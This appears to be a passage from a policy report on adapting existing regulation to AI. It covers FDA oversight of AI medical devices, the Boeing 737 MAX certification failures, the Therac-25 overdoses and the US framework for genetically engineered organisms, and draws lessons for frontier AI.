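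The largest difference is that an aviation regulator can reject the committee's work. If SC-205 had produced a poor document, the FAA could have left it out of its circular, and companies would have had little reason to use it. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 requires large frontier developers to publish how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice. This gives the standards some legal relevance, but the state doesn't decide which are good enough. The EU comes closer to the aviation model, because the Commission had to judge the code of practice before developers could rely on it.

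Standards bodies could improve how incident data is shared on their own, but only a legislature can create a power to refuse. The complaints about SC-205 suggest that this power is of limited use without specialists who can follow the drafting line by line. The UK's institute employs people who could do this for frontier models, but it has no legal authority to reject a developer's methods.

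## What happened when medical-device law met software that keeps changing?

An avionics company can freeze a neural network before certification and leave it unchanged for years. Makers of medical software usually want to keep changing theirs, because updates fix faults and a diagnostic model often improves when its developer retrains it on images from more hospitals. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates this software under a framework that Congress wrote in 1976, mostly for hardware. The agency first tried assessing developers instead of individual products, but concluded that its statute hindered this approach. Congress then gave it the narrower power to approve some changes in advance.

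### Three routes to market

Device law has three risk classes, and the class largely determines the route.

| Route | Typical device | What the company has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Moderate risk, with a similar device already on sale | That the new device is "substantially equivalent" to the earlier one |
| De Novo classification | Low or moderate risk, with nothing similar on sale | That the device is reasonably safe and effective under controls the FDA sets for its type |
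| Premarket approval | High risk | Clinical evidence that this particular device is safe and effective |

In the first route, called 510(k), a company compares its device with an earlier one, the predicate, on intended use, technology and test performance. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* reported that 1,195 (96%) of the 1,247 AI devices listed in July 2025 were cleared through 510(k). A successful De Novo request creates a new type of device, which later companies can cite as a predicate.

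All three routes assess a device at one point in time and assume that it will stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A 510(k) comparison needs two fixed devices, and a clinical trial tests one version. If the company later makes a significant change, it generally has to file a new 510(k) or a supplement to its approval. The FDA's usual target for a 510(k) decision is 90 days of review, so a company that retrained a model every month would have three newer versions before it got a decision on the first.

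Regulators have good reason to review changes to medical software. In the 1980s, software errors in the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients radiation overdoses, some of them fatal. But requiring a new application can also delay an update that makes a device safer.

### Could the FDA assess the developer instead?

In July 2017 the FDA launched the Software Precertification Pilot Program, or Pre-Cert, to test whether a company with a good record of building and monitoring software could get a shorter review for each product. Nine organisations took part, including Apple, Samsung, Roche and the diabetes non-profit Tidepool.

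FDA's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), describes the design. FDA staff would first conduct an "excellence appraisal" of the company, covering matters such as product quality, patient safety and cybersecurity. A streamlined review of the individual product would follow, and the company would monitor the product's performance once it was in use.

The FDA tested precertification in two ways. Staff replaced some of the software documents in old applications with a summary of an appraisal of the company. They found that reviewers could work with just a statement that the company was precertified, or with a full report, but a medium-length summary raised more questions than it answered. For new products, the FDA planned to compare ordinary De Novo applications with mock packages built from the appraisal and the shorter review. The real applications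 still went through the normal process.

The second test ran into several legal obstacles:

- Federal paperwork law requires approval from the White House budget office before an agency collects identical information from ten or more people or companies. The FDA stopped at nine.
- It had to limit formal use of the new approach to De Novo applications, and few of the nine participants had a suitable device.
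- A De Novo decision sets controls for a whole type of device. Controls designed for the pilot would therefore have applied to competitors who had never joined it.
- The agency couldn't require participants to supply anything beyond what the statute already demanded. They volunteered a lot of information, but in forms that were hard to compare.

The FDA concluded in September 2022 that the approach was "not practical to implement under our current statutory and regulatory authorities". It said a new regulatory model would need legislation, which could add to the existing routes without replacing them.

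The pilot is unusually good evidence about the limits of adapting existing regulation, because the FDA wanted to adapt, spent five years trying, and recorded what stopped it. But some of the problems didn't come from the statute. The FDA hadn't set its criteria before the first appraisals, so the results were too vague to support decisions. It collected 250 possible measures of company performance, including counts of complaints, defects and withdrawn releases, and still couldn't identify a group of low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. It also found that company appraisals could not replace clinical and cybersecurity reviews for all moderate-risk devices.

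This second finding makes sense because a company might answer every complaint within a day and reverse a bad update within an hour, yet sell a model that misses tumours in dense breast tissue. Regulators couldn't detect the problem from the company's engineering record, or from complaints if nobody knew about the missed tumours. A new statute would have let the FDA run a proper trial of precertification, but the agency would still have needed to examine many of the products.

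The FDA also had an interest in asking for more power. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot* quotes the device lawyer Bradley Merrill Thompson, who thought the agency wanted more authority to demand data on products after sale. The legal obstacles are still real, and anyone can check them against the statute.

In the Pre-Cert pilot, the FDA tried to use facts about a company in place of facts about its product. For frontier AI, the pilot is a warning about this use of developer regulation, and proposals for an "FDA for AI" would have to take it into account. The company-wide duties that Ball and Ramakrishnan favour are much easier to justify, because they are meant for risks that don't belong to any single product.

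### Approving the changes in advance

The FDA had proposed a more modest idea in 2019, the predetermined change control plan. A company describes the changes it plans to make when it first applies, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. In December 2022 Congress gave these plans an explicit basis in the device statute. A company with an authorised plan can make changes consistent with it without a new application, as long as the device remains safe and effective. The FDA can also require the company to label the updated device or notify users.

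A plan has three parts, according to the FDA's draft *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices*, which would extend the approach to all kinds of devices. The company describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For AI, the FDA divides the second part, the "modification protocol", into managing data, retraining, evaluating performance and releasing the update. The agency issued its current AI guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

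Suppose a company sells a model that reads adults' chest X-rays and moves those with a suspected collapsed lung to the top of the radiologist's queue. When the FDA cleared it, the model had a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flagged 90 of every 100 collapsed lungs. Its specificity was 88%, so it also flagged 12 of every 100 X-rays without a collapsed lung. The plan for this device might work as follows.

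The company says it will retrain the model on more X-rays of adults and adapt it to two named makes of X-ray machine. It will test each new version on 1,000 X-rays that show a collapsed lung and 2,000 that don't, all from hospitals that supplied no training images. It may release a version only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is at least 88% for sensitivity and 85% for specificity. Sensitivity also can't be more than 3 percentage points below the cleared version's for any listed group, such as patients X-rayed on portable machines.

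A retrained version flags 920 of the 1,000 collapsed lungs. The interval for its sensitivity is

0.92 ± 1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 1,000),

or about 90.3% to 93.7%, so it passes. Its specificity is 87%, with a lower end of about 85.5%, which also passes. If the company had tested only 100 collapsed lungs and got the same 92%, the lower end would have been 86.7% and the version would have failed. The group rule needs plenty of images too, because with 100 collapsed lungs in a group the margin of error is about 6 points, twice the fall that the rule is meant to detect.

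In the impact assessment, the company has to make the case to the FDA that the trade-off is worthwhile before it trains the new version. In a hospital that takes 1,000 chest X-rays a week, 20 of them with a collapsed lung, the new version would flag about 21 more collapsed lungs a year and raise about 510 more false alarms. A radiologist might well accept that trade-off.

| Later change | Can the company release it under the plan? |
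|---|---|
| Retraining that passes every test | Yes |
| Support for one of the two named machines, with every test passed | Yes |
| Retraining that raises overall sensitivity to 93% but lowers it from 89% to 84% on portable machines | No, because it fails the group rule |
| Reading children's X-rays | No, because the plan covers only adults |
| Looking for lung tumours as well | No, because this is a new intended use |

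The FDA Group, a consultancy, also says that plans don't suit fixes for safety problems or recalls, new patient populations, or most changes that may need new clinical data. A company can't use a plan for a change it didn't foresee, which rules out many of the most urgent updates.

The company runs the tests and judges the results itself, so the details of the protocol matter a great deal. If it trained 20 versions, each with a true sensitivity of exactly 88%, each would have about a 2.5% chance of passing the sensitivity test by luck. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.975^20, or about 40%. A good protocol would therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh test images.

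These plans improve on filing a new application for every change, and they keep the FDA's judgement in the process. They require the developer to say in advance what will change and how to measure it. That is reasonable for a model that detects one condition in one kind of image, but it would be much harder for the developer of a general-purpose model, who often discovers what a new version can do only after training it.

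### What evidence supports the devices already on sale?

The FDA's public list of AI devices had 1,614 entries after its 4 September 2026 update, 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). A year earlier it had 1,451, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). The list goes back to 1995 and contains only ten devices from its first decade.

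The published evidence for these devices is often thin. Wu, Wu and colleagues examined the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices in *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021). The summaries for 126 of them described only retrospective studies, in which the developer runs the model on data that hospitals already collected. Such a study can show how often the model recognises a collapsed lung, but not whether radiologists who use it treat patients sooner or start to overlook cases it doesn't flag. The summaries for 93 of the devices reported no testing at more than one site.

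Public summaries leave out a lot, though. Carey noted in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* that when the FDA updated its list in July 2025, it omitted most of the information companies had submitted. A study missing from a summary may still be in the agency's files, but outsiders can't tell, which is a problem for a hospital deciding what to buy.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues linked 60 of 950 authorised AI devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error. Most of the recalled devices had not been through a clinical trial, but neither had most of the others, so this alone doesn't show that trials would have prevented the recalls. A recall can also be as minor as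 a software correction. The timing is more worrying, because better testing before sale is most likely to catch faults that appear within months.

### How far can a chain of similar devices drift?

Critics of the 510(k) route worry that small losses in performance can add up, because each device is compared only with an earlier one, its predicate. Suppose the first model detects 90% of cases, and reviewers accept each successor if its detection rate is no more than 2 percentage points below its predicate's. The fifth successor could then detect only 80%, although reviewers would have rejected it if they had compared it with the first model. The technology can also change from one device to the next. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger traced the predicates of AI devices in a 2023 article in *The Lancet Digital Health* and found that more than a third descended directly from devices without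 AI.

In 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, concluded that the 510(k) process was not designed to establish safety and effectiveness, and recommended replacing it. The FDA said the process should stay but that it was open to improvements, and in 2018 it proposed steering companies towards predicates no more than ten years old. The agency has also said that the AI-enabled devices on its list passed a "focused review" of safety and effectiveness, including whether the studies were diverse enough for the intended use, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*.

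The reply is partly right. FDA reviewers look at test results for the new device, so a company can't get a model cleared merely by pointing to an old one. But comparing a device with its predicate doesn't set a fixed minimum for performance, and using newer predicates doesn't prevent gradual decline. The FDA could do more by publishing minimum performance levels for common types of AI device, such as models that detect collapsed lungs.

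The 2022 statute removes one source of drift. If a company has changed its device under a predetermined plan, only the version that the FDA originally authorised can serve as a predicate. Otherwise a competitor could claim equivalence to a version that no FDA reviewer had seen.

### What did the FDA stop reviewing in 2026?

All of this concerns software that counts as a device. In 2016 Congress excluded some software from that definition, including certain tools that give recommendations to doctors. To qualify for the exclusion, such a tool must not analyse medical images, for example, and must let the doctor independently review the basis for its advice.

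The FDA read this exclusion narrowly in its 2022 guidance. Critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that some of the guidance's conditions had no basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). On 6 January 2026, the agency issued more permissive guidance on decision support and a new policy on wellness products, both without asking for public comment (Gonzalez and Newberger, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026).

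Under the old guidance, a tool that gave a doctor one specific recommendation was a device. The FDA still takes that view, but it now says it won't enforce the requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria. It applies the same "enforcement discretion" to some risk scores. The boundaries are quite fine:

| Product | Does the FDA expect to review it before sale? |
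|---|---|
| Software that tells a doctor a patient's future risk of heart trouble, based on weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | No |
| The same software, predicting the next 24 hours | Yes |
| The same software, using genetic data with no established relevance | Yes |
| A wristband that estimates blood pressure for general fitness | No, if it meets conditions on safety and accuracy and makes no medical claims |
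| The same wristband, sold to diagnose high blood pressure | Yes |

The wristband policy reversed the FDA's recent position. The agency had sent the wearables company WHOOP a warning letter arguing that measuring blood pressure was inherently connected with diagnosing disease. Under the new policy, a wellness product can suggest that the user see a professional, but it can't call the reading abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this restriction to confuse people, and leaving the reason out of a warning doesn't seem to make it safer.

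They think the FDA had been too cautious about some low-risk software, but they also question whether it now puts innovation ahead of patient safety. They are most concerned about risk scores. A doctor can look at the inputs to a heart-risk score and still have no way of knowing that the formula underestimates risk in women. Someone has to test it on enough women to find out, and the FDA will no longer check that the company did so before sale.

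Enforcement discretion lets an agency quickly change how widely it applies a law, because it doesn't have to amend the law. The FDA can withdraw that discretion just as quickly, so a company that relies on it has less security than one with a statutory exemption. Patients also have less protection than the law provides on paper.

### Generative AI

By September 2026 the FDA had not authorised any device that used generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist. These products raise all the problems above, and they can also invent facts or give different answers to the same question. Many will run on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company supplies and may update.

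On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper with 26 questions about how to regulate them. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes its main ideas. The agency would assess risk by how independently the software acts, from offering information to acting without supervision, and by how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Software that drafts a leaflet about sprained ankles for a nurse to check would rank low on both measures, while software that changed insulin doses by itself would rank high.

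The FDA would then test the device's competence through a process loosely modelled on medical training. The device would first take standard tests of its clinical knowledge and safety behaviour, much as a student sits exams. The company would then confirm the results in conditions closer to practice, for example by running the device silently alongside doctors and comparing its answers with theirs. After release, the company might repeat the tests periodically and have clinicians review samples of the output.

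Lenz observes that this is mostly familiar testing under new names. She also notes that the paper doesn't explain how a company should set the requirements for passing when acceptable answers can vary so much. Aviation has the same difficulty with neural networks. The comparison with doctors is also limited, because an examiner can assume that a doctor who handles ten varied cases well has understood something general, but a language model may pass the same ten cases and fail when a patient words a symptom differently.

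The FDA is considering accepting more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz writes that the agency has endorsed this trade before but been reluctant to make it in practice. She thinks the testing proposals fit existing processes but that the monitoring might need new powers. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* doesn't address whether the agency would need new legal authority. It is surprising to postpone that question after Pre-Cert. Congress has already asked for an assessment of the FDA's powers to oversee AI devices after release.

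More than 500 comments had arrived when RAPS published *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported the two scales but asked for refinements. Groups representing doctors and hospitals argued that developers should be responsible for safety and performance because they are best placed to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, 2026).

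Meanwhile, some products are reaching patients through TEMPO, a pilot linked to a Medicare programme for chronic disease. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce premarket authorisation for the devices it selects, but the companies must collect and report data on how patients fare. The agency plans to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas. It announced the first, the glucose-monitor maker Dexcom, in July 2026, and stated in *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) that it had not yet evaluated the effectiveness of devices in the pilot.

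Another participant is Limbic, whose product Unpacked uses generative AI for therapy. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026) describes Unpacked as apparently the first generative AI device on the US market that does substantial clinical work. One software layer checks each patient message, another checks each draft reply, and a supervising clinician receives safety alerts. Limbic can also replace the underlying language model. The design resembles run-time assurance in aviation, although a harmful reply is harder to detect than an aircraft in the wrong position.

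General-purpose chatbots mostly remain outside medical-device law, because software is a device only if it is intended for a medical purpose. A patient can describe chest pain to an ordinary chatbot and get an answer that the FDA would want to review if the same model were part of a product sold for diagnosis.

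## How have adapted regimes failed?

Regulators have extended old regimes to new technology and got it badly wrong for different reasons. The FAA had staff who could have assessed new flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, but they never saw a full description of it. When the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine began overdosing patients in 1985, health regulators had little experience with software. Since 1986, US agencies have regulated genetically engineered plants and animals under statutes that Congress wrote for pests, pesticides and drugs.

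### The 737 MAX: a new function under an old certificate

In 2011 Boeing decided to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus A320 by putting larger engines on the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967. The 737 sits close to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the engines further forward and higher. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In tight high-speed turns, pilots felt the control column slacken where the rules required a smooth change in force. To fix this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

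For the 737 MAX, Boeing applied to amend the 737's existing type certificate, the FAA's approval of the design. Under the "changed product rule", current requirements generally apply to the parts a manufacturer changes and to the parts those changes affect, while older requirements can still cover the rest. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, but that the rule didn't adequately address how systems interact with one another and with the crew.

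The sensors that measure angle of attack are the clearest example. Boeing hadn't changed them and MCAS didn't affect them, so they fell outside the review. But they strongly affected MCAS, because a false reading could now move the tail. The review team recommended that regulators also examine the areas "affecting a change".

### How dangerous did Boeing think MCAS was?

In Boeing's original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only in manoeuvres that airline passengers almost never experience. Boeing classified an unintended activation as major in normal flight and hazardous in more extreme manoeuvres. It met the guideline for a hazardous failure, once in 10 million flight hours, partly by assuming a one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in such a manoeuvre. The system itself then had to fail no more than once in 10,000 hours:

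1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that this wasn't a standard way to show compliance. In its view, the one-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing which flight tests to run.

A catastrophic rating would have ruled out the design, since a single failure must not cause a catastrophe and MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, alternating between the left and right sensors from flight to flight.

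Boeing avoided that rating by assuming that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement in one second and respond within three more. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so the stabiliser would move only about 1.1 degrees in those four seconds. The review team found no studies supporting the four-second assumption, and a NASA study of airline pilots had found much longer reactions. In November 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the outcome "catastrophic", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing never told the FAA about this result, and no rule specifically required it to.

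In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing made MCAS more powerful. Test pilots had found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speed, so managers extended the software to those conditions. It could now move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees, about four times as far as before. It also no longer needed the forces of a tight turn to activate, so a false sensor reading during an ordinary climb could trigger it. A full movement took about nine seconds. A crew that reacted in four seconds would stop it less than halfway through, but it would be complete before a crew that took ten seconds responded.

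Boeing didn't update its safety assessment to match. Its engineers judged that high speed was still the critical case. They also considered repeated activations no worse than a single one, because they assumed the crew would undo each movement before the next. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 the following March, it activated four times. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

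Other things went wrong too. A Lion Air mechanic had fitted a refurbished sensor that gave false readings. On the previous flight, an extra pilot in the cockpit had worked out that the crew should cut power to the stabiliser, but the captain didn't record this in the maintenance log. Still, regulators have to plan for bad sensors. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites a Bloomberg count of at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which birds, jetways or other equipment damaged these sensors on US aircraft.

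Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker, which was one reason its engineers didn't regard the MAX system as new. But the tanker's software used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and pilots could stop it by pulling back on the control column.

### What the FAA did not know

Boeing wanted 737 pilots to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. In June 2013 its employees noted that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to the existing speed trim system. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA approved the plan.

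This employee's role was based on delegation, an arrangement in which a regulator lets company staff make compliance findings on its behalf. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It initially kept approval of the safety analyses related to MCAS, but delegated that to Boeing too in the last few months before certification.

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, only 24 of them engineers, while Boeing's delegated organisation had about 1,500 people. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that two technical staff covered each Boeing programme, and that some of these staff had little experience. The shortage of experienced engineers is a greater concern than the ratio alone, because an overseer doesn't have to repeat all the work.

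On 30 March 2016, hours after managers approved the more powerful MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove it from the pilots' manual. The official, who didn't know about the redesign, agreed.

Boeing maintains that it repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS, including its wider operating range, and that FAA staff observed it on test flights. That may well be true, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the information reached separate groups in fragments, so few people could have seen its implications. The FAA wrote 88 issue papers on the MAX, but none specifically on MCAS. The review team believed that such a paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots use to raise the nose.

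The international team and the Transportation Department's inspector general reached conclusions similar to those in the House committee's report about how little FAA engineers knew. Democratic staff wrote the House report, and its language is sometimes heated. Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

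### Were the rules at fault, or the people applying them?

After the Lion Air crash, FAA staff drafted a review of how Boeing had certified MCAS. They found gaps in the information Boeing had supplied but no "noncompliances". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the regulatory system itself was flawed. The international team's findings point to faults in the rules and in how people applied them:

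| Problem | Fault in the rules or guidance | Fault in their application |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reassessed the sensors | The rule covered only changed parts and the parts they affected | None identified |
| Pilots needed more than four seconds | The FAA had no studies behind its guidance | Boeing used timings meant for test flights as a design assumption |
| The safety assessment described an older MCAS | The process had too few points at which a design change prompted a new review | Boeing didn't revise the assessment |
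| FAA engineers lacked a full description | It was unclear which items Boeing had to present | Boeing played down the novelty, and the FAA didn't put the pieces together |
| Delegated staff showed signs of being under pressure | None, since the FAA already prohibited undue pressure | Boeing didn't protect them from competing priorities |

The FAA had also left some guidance out of date for years. In 2001, a working group recommended changes to section 25.1309, the rule on system safety. The Joint Authorities Technical Review urged the FAA to speed up the work because applicants could still use what it called "geriatric guidance". The FAA adopted a new rule in 2024.

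### Delegation after the 2020 reform

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now give the FAA safety-critical information about their designs, including details of systems that can act without a pilot's command. Before the FAA delegates findings on a critical new design feature, it must check the assumptions about human behaviour that the feature relies on. AVweb's *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act"* lists other measures, such as an independent review of Boeing's delegated organisation and new whistleblower protections.

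The Act also removed the FAA's duty to delegate. In October 2018 Congress had told the agency to "delegate fully" the functions in a company's approved manual unless an inspection or other investigation showed a need for limits, according to the legal notes reproduced by CustomsMobile. That instruction came in the same month as the Lion Air crash, too late to affect the MAX's certification.

The FAA has kept delegation, and it renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years in May 2025. It has also told Congress about a newer requirement for delegated staff to have annual training.

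The FAA can delegate the task of issuing an airworthiness certificate for each new aircraft. It took this task back from Boeing for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing share the work, with each side issuing certificates in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). Funk (2026) reports in *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying its planes are airworthy* that the two produced similar findings. The FAA returned the whole task to Boeing in July 2026.

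Having the FAA and Boeing issue airworthiness certificates in alternating weeks was a sensible way to rebuild trust, because the FAA could compare Boeing's inspections with its own. But as Airways points out, these certificates are for individual aircraft rather than for a type's design. The comparison therefore can't show whether the FAA would catch another design flaw like MCAS.

Congress is considering a bill to speed up the certification of electric air taxis and similar aircraft. It would require the FAA to publish a plan for improving issue papers, expected timelines and guidance on delegation, according to Inman, Fischer and colleagues (2026). The aircraft would be the first of their kind, so the FAA's knowledge of the design will matter at least as much as it did for the MAX.

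### The Therac-25: software replaces the safety hardware

The Therac-25 treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a metal target, using a beam about 100 times stronger than the one for electron treatment. A turntable put the right equipment in the beam's path for each kind of treatment. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient would get a massive overdose. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had fitted hardware interlocks to an earlier machine, the Therac-20, to prevent this, but relied on software instead for the Therac-25.

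AECL installed only 11 Therac-25 machines, according to lecture slides by Feitelson. Between June 1985 and January 1987, they overdosed six patients, several of whom died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) traced the overdoses to at least two programming errors.

The first error occurred only when the operator typed quickly. In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, entered "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and one part of the program missed any correction made during that time. The turntable moved to the electron position, but the beam stayed at X-ray strength. The screen displayed "Malfunction 54", which the operator's manual didn't explain. The operator was used to harmless error messages and pressed a key to continue, which gave the patient a second dose.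 He died five months later. The same error killed another patient at the hospital that spring. The hospital's physicist and the operator then practised typing until they could reproduce the error.

The second error came from a counter. During set-up, the program checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. The program added one to the counter on each pass, but the counter could hold only the numbers 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in the wrong place. This caused a fatal overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. A tester who pressed the button at 100 random moments would have had about a two-in-three chance of missing the fault.

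AECL's responses made things worse. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, its engineers couldn't reproduce the fault and suspected a small switch. They modified the machines and claimed to have made them at least 100,000 times safer. In December, a modified machine in Yakima gave its first overdose. Leveson and Turner report that nobody acknowledged this malfunction until the later accidents were understood. After the first overdose in Tyler, AECL's engineers told the hospital that they knew of no other overdoses. After the second Tyler overdose, the company advised hospitals to remove the key that operators used to go back and edit their entries.

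### What could a regulator without programmers have noticed?

AECL brought the Therac-25 to the US market through the FDA's 510(k) route, which compares a new device with older ones. That comparison was unlikely to reveal either programming error, and the FDA was still drafting a policy on software in 1987.

Reviewers could have noticed other problems without reading any code or knowing how to program. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, yet it put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion and gave no justification for that number.

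The missing interlocks were just as easy to see. In November 1985, before four of the six overdoses, Canada's radiation protection bureau asked AECL to add another hardware interlock, which would probably have prevented most of the harm. The Therac-20 had the same software error, triggered by typing, as the Therac-25, but because it had interlocks, the error only blew fuses.

US regulators were also slow to learn of the accidents, because hospitals had no duty to report them to the FDA. Once the agency knew about Tyler, it declared the machine defective and rejected AECL's first plan to fix it. It then kept asking for software documents and test plans, which AECL struggled to supply. The final plan, in 1987, included independent hardware protection. By then another patient had received a fatal overdose. In 1990 Congress required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries involving medical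 devices.

No government officially investigated the Therac-25 accidents, so information on how AECL developed the software is incomplete, as Leveson explains in *Medical Devices*. The coding errors were also unusual. Leveson and Turner observe that most computer-related accidents come from faulty requirements rather than faulty code. The MAX crashes fit this pattern, so better code reviews would have helped with the Therac-25 but not with MCAS. Hardware protection would have helped with the Therac-25 whatever the code contained, but Leveson warns in *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written three decades later, that software now often controls the hardware backups that remain.

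### Engineered organisms under borrowed statutes

In June 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology. Officials had concluded that existing statutes were largely adequate for engineered organisms. The Department of Agriculture would regulate plants that might be pests, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would regulate pesticides, and the FDA would regulate food and drugs. Each agency then had to find words in its own statute that fitted the new products, with some odd results:

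| Product | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Grass engineered with the help of a plant-infecting bacterium | The Department of Agriculture regulated it as a possible plant pest |
| Grass with a similar trait but no genetic material from a pest | The department decided that its rules didn't apply |
| Maize that produces its own insecticide | The EPA regulated the insecticide |
| Fast-growing salmon | The FDA regulated the inserted DNA as an animal drug |
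| Fluorescent aquarium fish | The FDA declined to regulate them |
| Mosquitoes engineered to reduce wild populations | The FDA handled them at first, then passed them to the EPA in 2017 |

The US Department of Agriculture's plant-pest rules covered most early genetically engineered crops only because of how developers made them. Developers usually inserted new genes with *Agrobacterium*, a bacterium that causes tumours in plants, so the rules treated the crops as possible pests. The lawn-care company Scotts avoided this by shooting DNA-coated particles into the cells of Kentucky bluegrass. The grass could survive a common weedkiller, and people might reasonably have worried that it would spread. But Scotts had used no genetic material from a pest, so in 2011 the department decided that the grass fell outside its rules.

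The FDA had to apply a law about drugs to a genetically engineered fish. The company AquaBounty had given Atlantic salmon a growth-hormone gene from another salmon species. US law defines a drug to include an article, other than food, intended to affect the structure or function of an animal's body, and the FDA reasoned that the inserted DNA met this definition.

The drug review covered whether the DNA harmed the fish, whether it made them grow faster, and whether people could eat them safely. Many critics were more worried about the salmon escaping and breeding in the wild, a risk that drug law wasn't written to address. The FDA approved the salmon in November 2015, about 20 years after AquaBounty first approached the agency. A federal judge upheld the agency's authority in 2019, but ruled in 2020 that it hadn't properly assessed the consequences of an escape. The approval remained in force.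 AquaBounty first sold the fish in the United States in 2021 and announced in December 2024 that it was ending its fish farming.

The Department of Agriculture tried to improve the plant rules in 2008 and 2017 but withdrew its proposals both times. In May 2020 it adopted a rule that paid more attention to a plant's new traits and less to how the developer had inserted them. The rule exempted plants with some changes that a breeder could have made by conventional means, such as a single deletion of DNA, and let companies decide for themselves whether their plants qualified. In December 2024 a federal court in California struck down the whole rule because the department hadn't adequately justified the exemptions. The decision brought back the old pest test, although the judge didn't find that the exempt plants were dangerous.

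The framework can reasonably be defended because it let farmers plant engineered crops in the 1990s without waiting for Congress to agree on a new law. More than 90% of US maize, soybeans and cotton now comes from engineered varieties. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no substantiated evidence that the engineered crops on sale were riskier to human health than conventional ones.

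Regulators have been less successful at confining products to their approved uses and sites. In 2000, a type of maize that the EPA had approved only for animal feed turned up in taco shells. Health officials tested people who reported allergic reactions and found no evidence that the maize was responsible, but food companies had to recall hundreds of products. Another Scotts grass spread from test plots in Oregon in 2003 and was still growing wild years later.

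The good health record is also weaker evidence for the framework than it looks. If these crops pose little risk to health, they would have had a good record under a poor regime too. So the record can't show how well the framework would have worked for a dangerous product, particularly one that fell outside every agency's definitions.

### Warning signs, and what a new agency could have changed

Boeing and AECL both drew confidence from an earlier product but left its safeguards out of the new one. MCAS on Boeing's earlier tanker had a second sensor, and AECL's Therac-20 had interlocks. An AI developer could make the same mistake by citing a chatbot's good record as evidence that an agent using the same model is safe, even though the agent can run commands without asking anyone.

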